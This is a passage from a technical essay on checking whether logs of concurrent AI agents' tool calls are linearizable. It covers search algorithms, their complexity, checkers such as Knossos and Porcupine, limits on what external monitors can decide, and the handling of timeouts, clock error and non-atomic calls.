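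Both runs are linearizable. A read that returns 0 goes after both writes in the order, and one that returns 1 goes before them. The read's place depends on a coin the writer flipped during the read. The scheduler used the same schedule in both cases, so it didn't need access to the result of the flip.

Golab and colleagues prove that strongly linearizable tools give the scheduler no such advantage, even if it can use the result of each coin flip immediately, as long as it has no access to later results. In general, no condition weaker than strong linearizability is enough. With a strongly linearizable tool, the order of all operations placed before a coin flip is already fixed when the coin lands.

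For agents, this means every log can pass its check even though bad outcomes happen more often than they would with an instantaneous tool. Developers who test agents against a simple mock tool could therefore underestimate the risk. This can happen without a malicious scheduler, because what an agent's model happens to write affects how soon the agent makes its next call, so the timing of calls can depend on random choices. The effect may well be small in practice, but auditors can't measure it by checking logs one at a time.

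### Shared state on several servers

Strong linearizability is harder to achieve when several servers hold copies of the shared state. A standard design called ABD keeps a register available as long as fewer than half of its servers crash. To write, a client asks a majority of the servers for the latest timestamp, chooses a larger one, and sends it with the new value to a majority. To read, a client asks a majority for the latest value and sends that value back to a majority before returning it. The register is linearizable, but an operation's place in the order is not fixed until its first round of messages ends.

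*Impossibility of Strongly-Linearizable Message-Passing Objects via Simulation by Single-Writer Registers* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) proves that a better design cannot remove this weakness. If servers can crash and messages can take arbitrarily long, no register with several writers can be strongly linearizable, and neither can a counter. The proof turns any such design into a shared-memory algorithm that uses only registers with one writer each, and an earlier theorem had shown that no such algorithm exists. A tool that sends every update through one server avoids the result, but it stops working when that server crashes.

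*Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021), by the same researchers, studies the effect on random choices. In one program it describes, processes 0 and 1 each write their own number to a shared register, and process 1 then flips a coin and publishes the result. Another process reads the register twice. It runs forever if the first reading matches the coin and the second is the other number, and otherwise it stops. With instantaneous registers, it stops with probability at least 1/2, whatever the scheduler does. With ABD registers, a scheduler that sees the coin can keep it running forever.

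Their remedy is to repeat the first round of messages and choose one of the results at random, so that the scheduler can't guarantee the register will use the result it influenced. With two rounds, the process stops with probability at least 1/8, and further rounds bring the probability closer to that for instantaneous registers. The modified register still isn't strongly linearizable, so a log would sometimes have to leave the order of its operations undecided for a while.

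## Can an order be recovered from a finished log?

An auditor who has only the log can find a linearization by trying orders systematically. Wing and Gong devised the standard search, which Lowe describes in *Testing for Linearizability*. It needs the log and a program that implements the sequential specification, but not the tool's code.

1. List the operations that could come first. An operation qualifies if no other remaining operation responded before its invocation.
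2. Pick one and run it on the specification program.
3. If the reply matches the log, remove the operation and return to step 1 with the rest.
4. If the reply doesn't match, or the rest of the log can't be ordered, undo the operation and pick another.

The search succeeds when it has removed every operation, and fails when it runs out of candidates.

In the budget log, A's `reserve(60)` got "ok", B's got "refused", and C's `read` returned 40. Only A and B can come first, because C started after A's response. If the search tries B first, the specification program still has 100 and replies "ok". The log has "refused", so the search undoes B and tries A. A's reply matches the log and leaves 40. B and C are now both candidates. The search tries B, which is refused, then C, which reads 40. Both match the log, so the search stops with the order A, B, C. It never tries A, C, B, which also fits.

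If C had read 100, the search would go as follows.

| Order tried | Specification's last reply | Reply in the log | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | ok | refused | undo B |
| A | ok | ok | continue |
| A, B | refused | refused | continue |
| A, B, C | 40 | 100 | undo C, then B |
| A, C | 40 | 100 | undo C, then A |

No candidates remain, so the history is not linearizable. Lowe's version then prints the longest opening stretch of the log that is linearizable, the response that breaks it, and the replies that would have been acceptable. Here, the response that breaks it is C's at time 9, and the only acceptable reply was 40. This shows the auditor where the log stops being linearizable, though the fault itself may have occurred earlier.

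### What the search costs

If *n* operations all overlap, there are *n*! orders to try, and many of them produce the same state. When two agents both read the budget, for instance, the order of the reads doesn't matter, yet the plain search may explore everything that follows twice. Lowe found that the plain search often failed to finish in a reasonable time. His improved version records each combination of placed operations and resulting state, and doesn't explore the same combination again.

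This helps a lot, but some logs remain hard. *Testing shared memories* (Gibbons and Korach, 1997) proved that the problem is NP-complete even for a register, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Athalye's *Testing Distributed Systems for Linearizability* gives a short hardness proof using a running total that also applies to a shared budget.

Suppose five agents reserve 7, 12, 19, 23 and 31 from a budget of 100, and all get "ok". A sixth agent's read returns 50, and all six operations overlap. The reservations total only 92, so they can succeed in any order. But the read can return 50 only if the reservations before it add up to 50. The checker therefore has to find a subset of the five numbers that sums to 50, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. Here 19 + 31 and 7 + 12 + 31 both work. With hundreds of overlapping reservations of large, irregular amounts,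 no known method is fast in every case.

Some tools are easier to check if every value in the log is distinct. *Efficient Linearizability Monitoring* (Abdulla, Grahn and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that take O(*n*²) time for stacks, O(*n* log *n*) for queues and O(*n*) for sets, where *n* is the number of operations. The set algorithm works even with repeated values. For queues, the paper proves that every faulty log contains two values that are enough to show the fault. In a task queue, for example, a second task is added when the first is already there, but comes out before anyone has started to remove the first. Stacks have no such shortcut, because a stack's log can be faulty even though removing any single value would make it acceptable.

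Abdulla and colleagues make values distinct by wrapping the tool in a layer that tags each value with the caller's identity and a counter. A gateway, meaning software that relays agents' calls to a tool, could do the same for tasks entering a queue. It must add the tags during the run, since nobody can add them to a finished log. Tags also don't help with the budget, because a read returns a total rather than a value an agent put in.

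The time needed to check a log with repeated values depends mainly on the number of processes, *k*. Lee and Mathur (2026), in *Fixed Parameter Tractable Linearizability Monitoring*, check a queue's log in time O(*k*·2^(2*k*)·*n*²). They give a faster method for counters, semaphores and other objects whose state depends on which operations have happened but not on their order. The budget is one of these objects, because the successful reservations determine its balance. If the checker keeps a running balance, the time it takes grows as *n*·*k*·2^*k*.

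The table applies both formulas to a log of 1,000 operations, ignoring constant factors and assuming a billion steps per second.

| | 4 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Queue: steps | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Queue: time | 1 second | 700 years |
| Budget: steps | 64,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Budget: time | under a millisecond | 21 seconds |

These are worst cases, and real logs can be far easier to check. Lee and Mathur's program checked a queue's log of about a million operations by ten processes in roughly four seconds, although the formula gives about 10¹⁹ steps.

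The number of agents also matters less than the number of calls in progress at once, because the check uses only the calls' intervals. If 20 agents never have more than four calls in progress at once, the auditor can relabel the calls as coming from four processes without changing which orders fit. Agents spend much of their time waiting for their models to generate text, so such limited overlap may be common.

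### Calls that never got a response

An unanswered call may or may not have taken effect, and the search has to allow for both. Kyle Kingsbury, who writes as Aphyr and built a checker called Knossos, calculated that ten calls in progress with no responses allow 9,864,101 possible histories, because any subset of them may have happened, in any order. In his experiments, listing every order and testing each one started to break down at 12 to 16 operations.

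Unanswered calls also make a log harder to check. A call normally stops overlapping new ones once it gets a response, but an unanswered call overlaps every call after it. Each one adds one to *k* for the rest of the log, which roughly quadruples the bound for a queue and at least doubles it for the budget. A log from four agents with 16 timed-out calls between them can be as hard to check as one from 20 busy agents. The auditor can leave out unanswered reads, though, because they change nothing.

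Treating a timeout as the end of the call saves time but can produce false alarms, because the request may still take effect later. Suppose A's `reserve(60)` times out at 5, and C then reads 100 and later 40. If A's call ended at 5, no order fits. If the reservation had taken effect by 5, the first read would have returned 40, and if it had never taken effect, the second would have returned 100. But the request may have been delayed and taken effect between the two reads. Engineers at S2, a company that provides append-only data streams, made this mistake when they first checked their own service, and their checker reported violations that had not occurred. They fixed it by setting the end of each such call after everything else in the log.

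If an agent continues after a timeout, the auditor has to treat its later calls as coming from a new process, because the old call may still be in progress. Retries are a further problem because the same request may take effect twice.

### Checkers on real stores

Kingsbury used Knossos to test etcd, a database that Kubernetes and other systems use to store the state of a computing cluster. *Jepsen etcd and Consul* describes five client processes that read and changed a single value at random while the test repeatedly cut network connections between the servers. Knossos rejected the log of the first run, although the results looked fine to the eye. Kingsbury was surprised enough to spend another week checking his tools.

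The fault was a stale read. A compare-and-set changed the value from 1 to 4 and completed, but a later read returned 1. Knossos had found nearly 13,000 ways to order the operations before that read, and all of them left the value at 4. The stale read happened because a server acting as leader answered reads from its own copy without checking whether the other servers had chosen a newer leader. Jepsen, Kingsbury's testing project, dates this finding to 2014 and reports that version 3.0 of etcd's interface made linearizability the default for everything except watches, which notify clients of changes.

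According to Aphyr's *Computational techniques in Knossos*, Knossos took minutes to check logs of 150 to 200 entries from five processes, even on a machine with 24 cores. Athalye could not get it to check his own logs, which held thousands of events from tens of clients, so he wrote a checker called Porcupine. He found it thousands of times faster than Knossos, and it could check logs of that size in a couple of seconds.

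The etcd project now checks recorded histories as part of its tests. In one documented example, a server crashed and lost its last write. In the log, a successful write numbered 168 was followed by replies that still carried the number 167. The checker rejected the log in about a fifth of a second.

A check can also end without an answer. Jepsen's *Knossos* documentation lists "unknown" as a third verdict, for cases such as running out of memory. An auditor shouldn't count an unknown result as a pass.

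### Facts common to every order

If a checker finds an order, anyone can confirm that it fits by replaying it on the specification program. But a checker normally stops at the first order it finds, and an auditor can assert only facts that hold in every linearization. The auditor can use the definition of a linearization to test whether a fact meets this standard, one fact at a time.

To test whether operation *e* came before operation *f*:

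1. Check that the log is linearizable. If no order fits, every claim about "all fitting orders" is trivially true.
2. Add the reverse as a constraint, so that *f* must come before *e*. In the search, this means never picking *e* while *f* remains.
3. Search again. If no order fits, *e* comes before *f* in every linearization. If one does, it is a counterexample, and the auditor can't assert the fact.

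In the budget log, real time puts A before C. To test whether A came before B, we look for a linearization with B before A. The search has already ruled that out, so A comes before B in every linearization. To test whether B came before C, we look for one with C before B. The search returns A, C, B, so the log does not determine the order of B and C.

In the example with five reservations, 24 of the 720 possible orders fit the log. All 24 place the reservation of 31 before the read and the reservation of 23 after it. The other three reservations could be on either side of the read, but the reservation of 19 is always on the opposite side from those of 7 and 12. This constraint can't be expressed as a list of which operation came before which, but the auditor can test it in the same way, by searching for an order that fits the log and violates the constraint.

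The auditor can also test whether an unanswered call took effect by removing it and searching for an order again. If no order fits without it, the call must have taken effect.

If a checker doesn't accept extra constraints, an auditor can edit a copy of the log instead. To require B before A, the auditor chooses an instant *t* while both calls are in progress, moves B's response back to *t* and moves A's invocation to just after *t*. If other calls start or finish during the overlap, the auditor has to try one *t* in each gap between those events. In the budget log, both calls are in progress from 2 to 6 and no other call starts or finishes then, so *t* = 4 is enough. Any order that fits an edited log also fits the original, because the edits only shorten the intervals.

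Each overlapping pair needs only one such test, because the order from the first search already shows that one direction is possible. For large logs this is still a lot of searching, so an auditor would probably test only the facts that matter to the investigation.

A single order is easy to verify, but a fact common to all valid orders depends on a search that found no exception, so it is only as reliable as the checker. Abdulla and colleagues found that one earlier published algorithm rejected a linearizable log, and its designers confirmed the error. In this procedure, such an error could make a fact appear common to all valid orders when one of them contradicts it. Running a second, independent checker on the important facts would reduce the risk. The facts also depend on each recorded interval containing the moment when the operation took effect, which a log kept outside the tool may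 not guarantee.

### Specifying real tools

Checkers need the specification as a program that takes the current state, a request and the logged reply, and determines whether the reply is allowed and what the new state is. Athalye's specification of a key-value store is under ten lines of code. Some of the tools that agents use are much harder to specify than others, as three simplified examples show.

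A code repository is a fairly easy case. The state records which commit each branch points to. A fetch returns that commit. A push moves the branch from an old commit to a new one, and succeeds only if the branch still points to the old one. Each commit has its own identifier, so a fetch usually shows which push it followed. Automatic merging is harder to specify because the program has to reproduce the merge.

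A search index's state is the set of documents in it, and a query should return the best matches. If the vendor doesn't publish its ranking method, outsiders can't compute the correct reply. The auditor could instead require only that every result be in the index and match the query. This check would catch a result that another agent had already deleted, but it would reveal little about missing results. Suppose one agent adds an incident report while another searches for it and doesn't find it. The search came first if the index must return every match, but either order is possible if the index may leave matches out.

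An email tool may reply "accepted" to every message, regardless of what happened before. Its specification is then easy to write but nearly useless, because every order that respects real time satisfies it. The check can't fail, so it adds nothing to what the timestamps already show. It becomes informative only if the agents also use operations whose replies depend on earlier ones, such as listing the sent folder.

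A budget tool that may refuse any request because of rate limits also leaves little to check. The order B, A, C now fits as well, so we can conclude only that A came before C, which was clear from the times alone. If the specification also lets reads return old balances, the check accepts even the log in which C read 100.

A specification can also be loose by accident because its author simplified the state. S2's engineers recorded only a stream's length and a fingerprint of its last record, although a real read can return any earlier record. They accepted this because other tests covered the rest, but noted that different histories could produce the same state.

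A specification stricter than the real tool causes the opposite problem, making correct behaviour look like a fault. The etcd project warns that errors in its model can cause false alarms. According to CNCF's *Autonomous testing of etcd's robustness* (2025), a testing campaign that simulated 4.5 years of use found several faults in etcd and a flaw in its checker's model. The project therefore lets developers run a corrected model on old reports. Auditors should likewise keep the raw log as well as the verdict.

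It may be easier to improve the tool's replies than to write a cleverer specification. If the budget tool gave different replies for "not enough money" and "too many requests", its specification could be strict about the first and loose about the second, and B's refusal for lack of money would again show that A came first. Version numbers also help. In etcd's lost write, the version number's fall from 168 to 167 was enough to reveal the fault, whatever the data contained.

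## What can a log kept outside an opaque tool establish?

A checker takes each call's start and end times from the log as given. Callers of an opaque tool see only the request and the reply, so the agents' side has to supply those times. Typically the harness writes one entry before it sends a call and another after it receives the reply. The operating system may pause the program or the network may delay the message between the first entry and the call's arrival, and the log doesn't show for how long.

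Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025), in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, worked out what such records can establish. They study monitors, which are programs that check a system while it runs. In their model, each process repeats six steps:

1. Choose a call.
2. Read and write a shared memory, for instance to log the call.
3. Send the call to the tool.
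4. Receive the reply.
5. Read and write the shared memory again.
6. Report a verdict on the tool's behaviour so far, such as "yes" or "no".

Steps 3 and 4 don't touch the shared memory, so no other process can observe when they happen. A harness that logs calls to a vendor's service fits the paper's model closely, though the paper doesn't discuss AI agents.

### Two runs that no log can tell apart

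Suppose the tool stores a single number, initially 0. In round *r*, agent 1 writes *r* and agent 2 reads. The first run goes like this in every round:

1. Agent 1 chooses `write(r)` and finishes its logging before the call.
2. Agent 2 chooses `read` and finishes its logging before the call.
3. Agent 1 sends `write(r)` and receives its reply.
4. Agent 2 sends `read` and receives *r*.
5. Agent 1 finishes its logging after the call and reports a verdict.
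6. Agent 2 does the same.

Each write finishes before the start of the read that returns its value, so the history is linearizable. The second run is the same except that steps 3 and 4 are swapped, so agent 2 receives *r* before agent 1 has sent it. Agent 2 reads 1 in the first round, when nobody has written anything, so this history is not linearizable.

Yet each agent goes through the same states in both runs. It finds the same entries in the shared memory before its call, gets the same reply, and finds the same entries afterwards. It therefore reports the same verdicts in both runs.

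This rules out even a monitor that may make mistakes. Suppose we require only that every process eventually stop reporting "no" if the history is linearizable, and report "no" infinitely often if it isn't. In the first run, both agents must eventually stop. They then stop in the second run too, which is wrong. A stricter monitor, which never reports "no" for a linearizable history and reports it at least once for any other, can't exist either, because a shared flag that made every process keep reporting "no" after the first one would turn it into a monitor of the lenient kind.

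Few real tools return a value before anyone has sent it, but the same swap hides a common fault. It is correct for agent 2 to read the old value if agent 1 writes afterwards. If the two exchanges are swapped, the read returns the old value after the write has finished, which is a stale read like the one Kingsbury found in etcd.

*On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña, 2026) proves that a monitor can't report every true precedence between calls and no false ones, even if its log has the exact real-time order of all its own entries and it can use any shared-memory instruction. A tool's reply hands control back to the caller, while a log entry is a separate step that comes earlier or later. One call's reply and another call's start can both fall into the gaps around the entries, and the log is then the same whichever came first.

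### Which properties a monitor can decide

Castañeda and Rodríguez also prove a much wider theorem, that monitors can decide a property only if it is real-time oblivious. A property is real-time oblivious if a correct history stays correct when a finite opening stretch of it is rearranged, as long as each agent's own events stay in order. The theorem holds for any set of verdicts, including sets with "maybe", and for any requirement on the verdicts.

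The proof builds any rearrangement from a finite number of swaps, each of two events by different agents. To move an event of agent 2 ahead of an event of agent 1, it first moves agent 2's intervening logging steps ahead of agent 1's event. This may change the verdicts, but the history at the tool stays the same, so a correct monitor must still accept that history. The proof then moves agent 2's event itself. This changes the history, but no agent can detect the change, so the verdicts stay the same and the monitor accepts the new history too. If the monitor is always right, the new history must be correct.

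The theorem has three main assumptions. The processes are asynchronous, so a step may take any length of time and no process has a reliable clock. Monitors never wait for each other. The tool is a black box that may produce any history.

Some useful audit rules are real-time oblivious, as the theorem requires. One is a limit of ten calls per agent. Another is a rule that successful reservations must not exceed 100 in total, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Adding up the grants would therefore expose a faulty budget tool that gave 60 to each of two agents. But linearizability is not real-time oblivious, and neither is a rule that agent A's approval must finish before agent B's deployment begins.

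Even when a requirement passes the test, a monitor may never be able to safely give a final "no". Suppose a counter must show the right total at some point after the increments stop. This requirement is real-time oblivious, but a counter that still reads 0 may catch up later, so the monitor can't rule that it has failed.

Sequential consistency fails even though it ignores real time between agents, because Castañeda and Rodríguez require every opening part of a history to be sequentially consistent. In the swapped run, agent 2 reads 1 before anyone has called `write`. An auditor who tests only the finished log avoids this problem. If every call has a reply, the test's result depends only on each agent's own sequence of calls and replies, which the log contains.

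### What the log still guarantees

An outside log can miss violations of linearizability, but if the harness records each call at the right moments, it can't invent any. Suppose operation *e* reaches the tool at time *i*(*e*) and its reply leaves at *r*(*e*), while the log gives the times *I*(*e*) and *R*(*e*). The harness logs before sending and after receiving, so

*I*(*e*) < *i*(*e*) < *r*(*e*) < *R*(*e*).

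If the log shows that *e* precedes *f*, then *R*(*e*) < *I*(*f*), and therefore

*r*(*e*) < *R*(*e*) < *I*(*f*) < *i*(*f*).

So *e* did precede *f*. The log may omit some real precedences, but every one it contains is real. A linearization has to keep every precedence, so any order that fits the true history also fits the log. If no order fits the log, then none fits the true history, and the tool has broken its specification.

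The converse fails, because a log can pass the check when the true history at the tool would not. In the version of the budget log we need here, A's `reserve(60)` gets "ok" by time 6, and C's `read` starts at 7 and wrongly returns 100. Suppose those are the true times at the tool, but C's harness logged its call at 5.5 and didn't send it until 7, perhaps because it was waiting for a person's approval. C's read then overlaps A's reservation in the log, so the order C, A, B now fits and the stale read passes the check. A harness can reduce this risk by writing its entry immediately before it sends the call, after any approval or queueing.

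Because the log's intervals are wider, every linearization of the true history is also a linearization of the log. If the tool was linearizable in that run, which a passed check doesn't prove, any fact common to all the log's linearizations also holds for the true history. The log may, however, leave the order of more pairs of operations undecided.

*A Reliable Non-Intrusive Runtime Verification Framework for Linearizability* (2026) applies this approach to Java programs. The framework needs only the name of a class and its methods, and its developers guarantee that it raises no false alarms. Many other tools insert code into the program, which changes its timing and can hide faults.

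In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, a monitor with slower logging missed more violations. They ran a deliberately faulty queue 100 times at each of several thread counts. A monitor that numbered its entries from one central counter caught the fault in every run. A second monitor split the counter across the threads and added up the parts for each entry, which took longer and slightly widened the logged intervals. It missed the fault in some runs with fewer than 16 threads.

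### Timestamps that come too late

The guarantee no longer holds if the harness timestamps a call after the tool has received it. Suppose A's reservation runs from 0 to 6 and takes effect at 5.5, and C correctly reads 100 between 3 and 5. C's harness buffers its log entries and timestamps them only when it writes them out, at 7 and 7.1. The log then shows C starting after A had finished and still reading 100. No order of the calls is consistent with that log, so the check reports a stale read that never happened.

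The possible errors depend on where the two timestamps fall, as Rodríguez and colleagues prove.

| Invocation timestamp | Response timestamp | Can miss a precedence? | Can invent a precedence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call starts | After the call ends | yes | no |
| After the call starts | Before the call ends | no | yes |
| Before the call starts | Before the call ends | yes | yes |
| After the call starts | After the call ends | yes | yes |

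A log can hide a violation if it misses a precedence, or cause a false alarm if it invents one. C's buffered log belongs in the last row. A log with only one timestamp per call is no better, because it gives no interval. Rodríguez and colleagues see the same trade-off in tracing systems such as Google's Dapper, which record only the entry and exit of each service call.

Buffering is harmless if each entry keeps the timestamp from the moment of the event. The auditor then has to sort by those timestamps instead of by arrival, because network delays can bring reports to a monitor in any order (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019, *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*). A live monitor also has to allow for reports still in transit. If B's refusal arrives before any entry about A's reservation, nothing in the log explains the refusal yet, and the monitor may raise an alarm too early.

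### Putting a wrapper around the tool

Castañeda and Rodríguez found a way to recover most of what the theorem rules out. They put a thin layer of code around the black box and verify the box and this wrapper together as if they were the tool. For each call, the wrapper does the following:

1. It adds the call to a shared list.
2. It sends the call to the box and receives the reply.
3. It takes a snapshot of the list, which gives all agents' entries as they stood at one instant.
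4. It returns the reply with the snapshot, which they call the call's view.

They call the result a timed version of the box, though it uses no clock. If *f* is missing from *e*'s view, the box answered *e* before *f* joined the list, and so before the box received *f*. The monitor records that *e* precedes *f*. If each call is in the other's view, the monitor treats them as overlapping.

The wrapper makes its records outside the box's interval but inside its own, so the first row of the table applies to the box and the second to the wrapper. Every precedence the monitor records also holds at the box, and the monitor misses none that holds at the wrapper's edge, where agents make their calls. It therefore eventually detects any history that isn't linearizable at the wrapper's edge, and it raises an alarm only if the box has behaved incorrectly.

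Suppose A calls the wrapper at 0, the box replies "ok" at 6, the wrapper takes its snapshot at 6.5, and A gets the reply at 7.5. C calls the wrapper at 7, joins the list at 7.2, and then gets a reading of 100 from the box. The two calls overlap at the wrapper's edge, so C's reading is acceptable there. But C isn't in A's view, so the monitor places A before C and raises an alarm.

By a strict standard this alarm is a mistake, because the history at the wrapper's edge is linearizable. Castañeda and Rodríguez allow it because the agents would have observed the same things in a run where A got its reply before C called, and that run would be incorrect. They call this predictive verification: the monitor may reject a correct run only if it has evidence that the tool can produce an incorrect one. For an auditor, the argument about wider intervals adds that the tool itself had already broken its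 specification in this run, since it answered A at 6 and received C's read after 7.2.

The method can check linearizability for any object whose operations are possible in every state. The budget tool qualifies, but a task queue qualifies only if `take` has a defined reply when the queue is empty. Even with the wrapper, the method cannot check some other properties, such as eventual consistency of an append-only ledger.

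The tool needs no changes, but each call requires an extra write and a snapshot. According to *Towards Efficient Runtime Verified Linearizable Implementations* (2024), the fastest known snapshot algorithms are hard to implement, while the simplest take many steps or may not finish. The paper replaces the snapshot with a collect, which reads the agents' entries one at a time. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues on a 64-core machine, with 64 threads and 10,000 operations per thread, a run took about 700 milliseconds with the central counter and about 575 with either the collect or the divided counter. That is roughly 60 to 70 microseconds per operation in each thread, far less than the seconds an agent spends on model inference. Agents on separate machines would also have to wait for network messages.

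The collect has an odd property that matters to anyone who wants a single ordered list. Rodríguez and colleagues describe four operations for which the monitor answers as follows:

- *e* precedes *f*: yes
- *g* precedes *h*: yes
- *g* precedes *f*: no
- *e* precedes *h*: no

Both "yes" answers are true. But if we treat each "no" as proof that the second operation started before the first one ended, then *e* ended before *f* started, *f* started before *g* ended, *g* ended before *h* started, and *h* started before *e* ended. These four orderings form a cycle, so they can't all be true. An auditor should therefore read "no" as "not established".

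### Certificates and dishonest recorders

*Asynchronous Wait-Free Runtime Verification and Enforcement of Linearizability* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2023) uses indirect verification to build "self-enforced" implementations, whose outputs are guaranteed to be linearizable. These implementations can also produce a certificate of linearizability, which the paper recommends for accountability and forensic work.

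For agents, a certificate could consist of the recorded history and one order of calls that fits it, though the tool may have acted in a different order. The wrapper would have to run its check before releasing each reply, which could take a long time when many calls overlap. Withholding a bad reply also wouldn't undo what the tool had already done, such as sending an email.

A certificate also depends on honest records. In *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026) consider several recorders that pool their partial records of a run, when up to *t* of them may hide or invent events. They prove that every honest recorder can recover the full run only if at least 2*t* + 1 recorders saw each event. If only 2*t* saw a real event, *t* liars could hide it, and the *t* honest reports would look just like *t* false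 reports of an event that never happened. Someone who relies on the recorders' verdicts about linearizability also needs *t* + 1 matching verdicts.

A log can withstand one dishonest recorder only if three recorders see each event and two agree on the verdict. The agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited fall well short of this because only the harness writes the record.

### Admitting one call at a time

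A gateway can avoid the theorem by making agents wait, sending each call to the tool only after it has received the reply to the previous one. Calls then never overlap at the tool, and the gateway's sequence is the only order that respects real time. The auditor can replay the calls in that order and compare the replies with the logged ones, without searching for an order that fits. Delays between the agent and the gateway don't affect this check.

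This limits how much work the agents can do. If a tool takes half a second per call, the gateway can admit two calls a second. Twenty agents that each try to call it every five seconds would need four calls a second and would spend much of their time queueing. Linearizability can be checked one tool at a time, so each tool can have its own gateway, and a slow search service needn't delay calls to the repository.

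Lost replies are a worse problem. If a call times out, the gateway can't tell whether the tool is still working on it. If the gateway admits the next call, the two may overlap, and if it keeps waiting, one lost reply stops every agent. The method also fails if a call's effects continue after its reply, or if agents can reach the tool by another route.

A gateway that logs calls without holding any back is less disruptive. The intervals it records still contain the true ones but are usually narrower than those the agents record, because they leave out delays between the agent and the gateway. Its log therefore misses fewer violations than the agents' logs do.

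### Clocks with known error bounds

Reliable clocks remove part of the asynchrony that the theorem assumes. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) lists distributed clocks as an obstacle to checking the order of events on different machines, but an auditor can correct for clock errors if their maximum size is known.

If every clock is within ε of the true time, the auditor can move each logged invocation back by ε and each logged response forward by ε. The widened intervals again contain the true ones, so the auditor won't infer a precedence that didn't occur. For calls logged on different machines, the auditor can say that *e* preceded *f* only if *f*'s invocation timestamp is more than 2ε later than *e*'s response timestamp.

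Here is an example with ε = 50 milliseconds and times in seconds.

| Event | True time | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| C calls `read` | 6.000 | 6.050 |
| A receives "ok" | 6.040 | 5.990 |

The calls overlap for 40 milliseconds, so C may correctly read 100. But the raw timestamps show A finishing 60 milliseconds before C starts, and a check that used them would report a stale read. That gap is less than 2ε = 100 milliseconds, so the calls overlap in the corrected log, and a check of it raises no alarm. If C's timestamp had been 6.130, the gap would have been 140 milliseconds, and A would certainly have come first.

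The corrected log can still miss precedences, because the clocks don't show how long a call took to get from the harness to the tool. If that delay and the delay between the tool's reply and the log entry are each at most δ, the log shows every precedence with a true gap of more than 2δ + 4ε. The delays can hide 2δ of the gap, the clock errors 2ε, and the correction another 2ε. With δ = 20 milliseconds and ε = 50 milliseconds, the log shows every precedence with a gap of more than 240 milliseconds. Clocks accurate to within 1 millisecond reduce this threshold to 44 milliseconds.

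When one agent reacts to another's finished call, its model usually takes seconds to respond, so the gap between the two calls should be long enough to establish their order from the log. Calls that agents make independently can be much closer together, and the log will not establish the order of some of them.

Messages between agents can establish the order of events without clocks, as the post on the message board did for the write to the repository. But Rodríguez and colleagues point out that methods based on such messages, including the widely used vector clocks, cannot determine which event came first when the processes involved exchanged no information.

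Clock bounds can also fail. A virtual machine that resumes after a pause may run for a while with a clock that is minutes slow. Its timestamps would then create false precedences, and an auditor might be unable to detect the error from the log alone.

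## What if a tool call has no single moment of effect?

The method requires each call to take full effect at one instant between its invocation and its response. Calls to tools over a network often have no such instant. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) lists four ways a call can go wrong: it times out after the request is sent, its update stays invisible to readers for a while, only part of a compound action succeeds, or another agent has changed the state in the meantime.

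Four invented histories of the budget tool show which of these problems are compatible with linearizability. If a tool replies before it makes the change, or another agent sees a half-finished change, the log may have no linearization. A duplicated retry and a crash before the reply both fit the ordinary definition, as long as the log records every attempt. The problem in those two cases is that the agent no longer knows what it has done.

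### A reply before the change

Suppose the tool replies "ok" to A's reservation at time 6 but puts the request in a queue and doesn't lower the balance until time 10.

| Agent | Operation | Invocation | Response | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `reserve(60)` | 0 | 6 | ok |
| C | `read` | 7 | 9 | 100 |
| D | `read` | 11 | 12 | 40 |

A precedes C, so C should have read 40, and no order fits. The reservation takes effect at a single instant, but that instant comes after the response. If the "ok" had been lost, the otherwise identical log would pass, because A's call would still be pending and could take effect at any later time, which allows the order C, A, D. The fault is therefore the early reply, not the delay. The early reply can do damage, because an agent that asks for another 60 at time 7 may also get "ok".

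One repair is to split the call in two. `submit(n)` adds a request to a list and replies "accepted". The tool later runs `apply`, which takes a request off the list and subtracts the money if the balance covers it. The operations then fit the order `submit`, C's read, `apply`, D's read. No agent invokes `apply`, so the auditor has to add it to the history as a pending operation that begins with the submission.

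The drawback is that an agent that receives "accepted" instead of "ok" doesn't yet have the money and has to ask again later. The tool could set the money aside at once and settle later, but then the specification needs two balances, available and settled, and has to state which of them `read` returns.

Alternatively, the auditor can still treat the call as one operation and weaken the specification so that `read` may return any balance the budget held recently. The log also passes this way, but so would a log in which C read from a stale cache.

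The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to tools, makes this kind of split explicit in an optional extension called *Tasks*. A server can answer a tool call with a task ID instead of a result, and the client then polls until the task finishes. The server must durably create the task before it sends the ID. An auditor can treat the original call as `submit` and look for the effect between that call and the first poll that returns "completed".

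A status of "completed" means the result is available, and that result can be an error from the tool. The extension doesn't tie the status to the moment when other agents can see the change. The server decides for each request whether to create a task, so the auditor has to check the type of each reply instead of relying on the tool's name.

### A change that others see half done

Now suppose a tool offers `book(60)`, which takes 60 from the budget and then creates a booking.

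1. A calls `book(60)` at 0, and the tool takes the money at 2.
2. C calls `read` at 3 and gets 40 at 3.5.
3. C calls `list_bookings` at 4 and gets an empty list at 4.5.
4. The tool creates the booking at 5, and A gets "ok" at 6.

C's first reply requires A's call to have taken effect by 3.5, and its second requires A's call to take effect after 4. Both parts of the change happen between A's invocation and response, but there is no single instant at which the whole change takes effect.

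If C had made only one of these calls, the log would pass the check. It would also pass if C had listed the bookings first and then read the balance, because A's call could go between the two. The check catches a half-finished change only if the replies expose it, so a passing log is weak evidence that the tool makes both changes together.

Splitting `book` into `debit` and `create_booking` gives an order that fits: `debit`, `read`, `list_bookings`, `create_booking`. But the specification no longer requires the two halves to happen together, so a tool that took the money and never made the booking would also pass. Mansoor and colleagues list that failure and note that the tool may still report success. The auditor would need a separate rule for the pair, or the operator would need a transactional runtime, such as Atomix, meant to keep the halves together.

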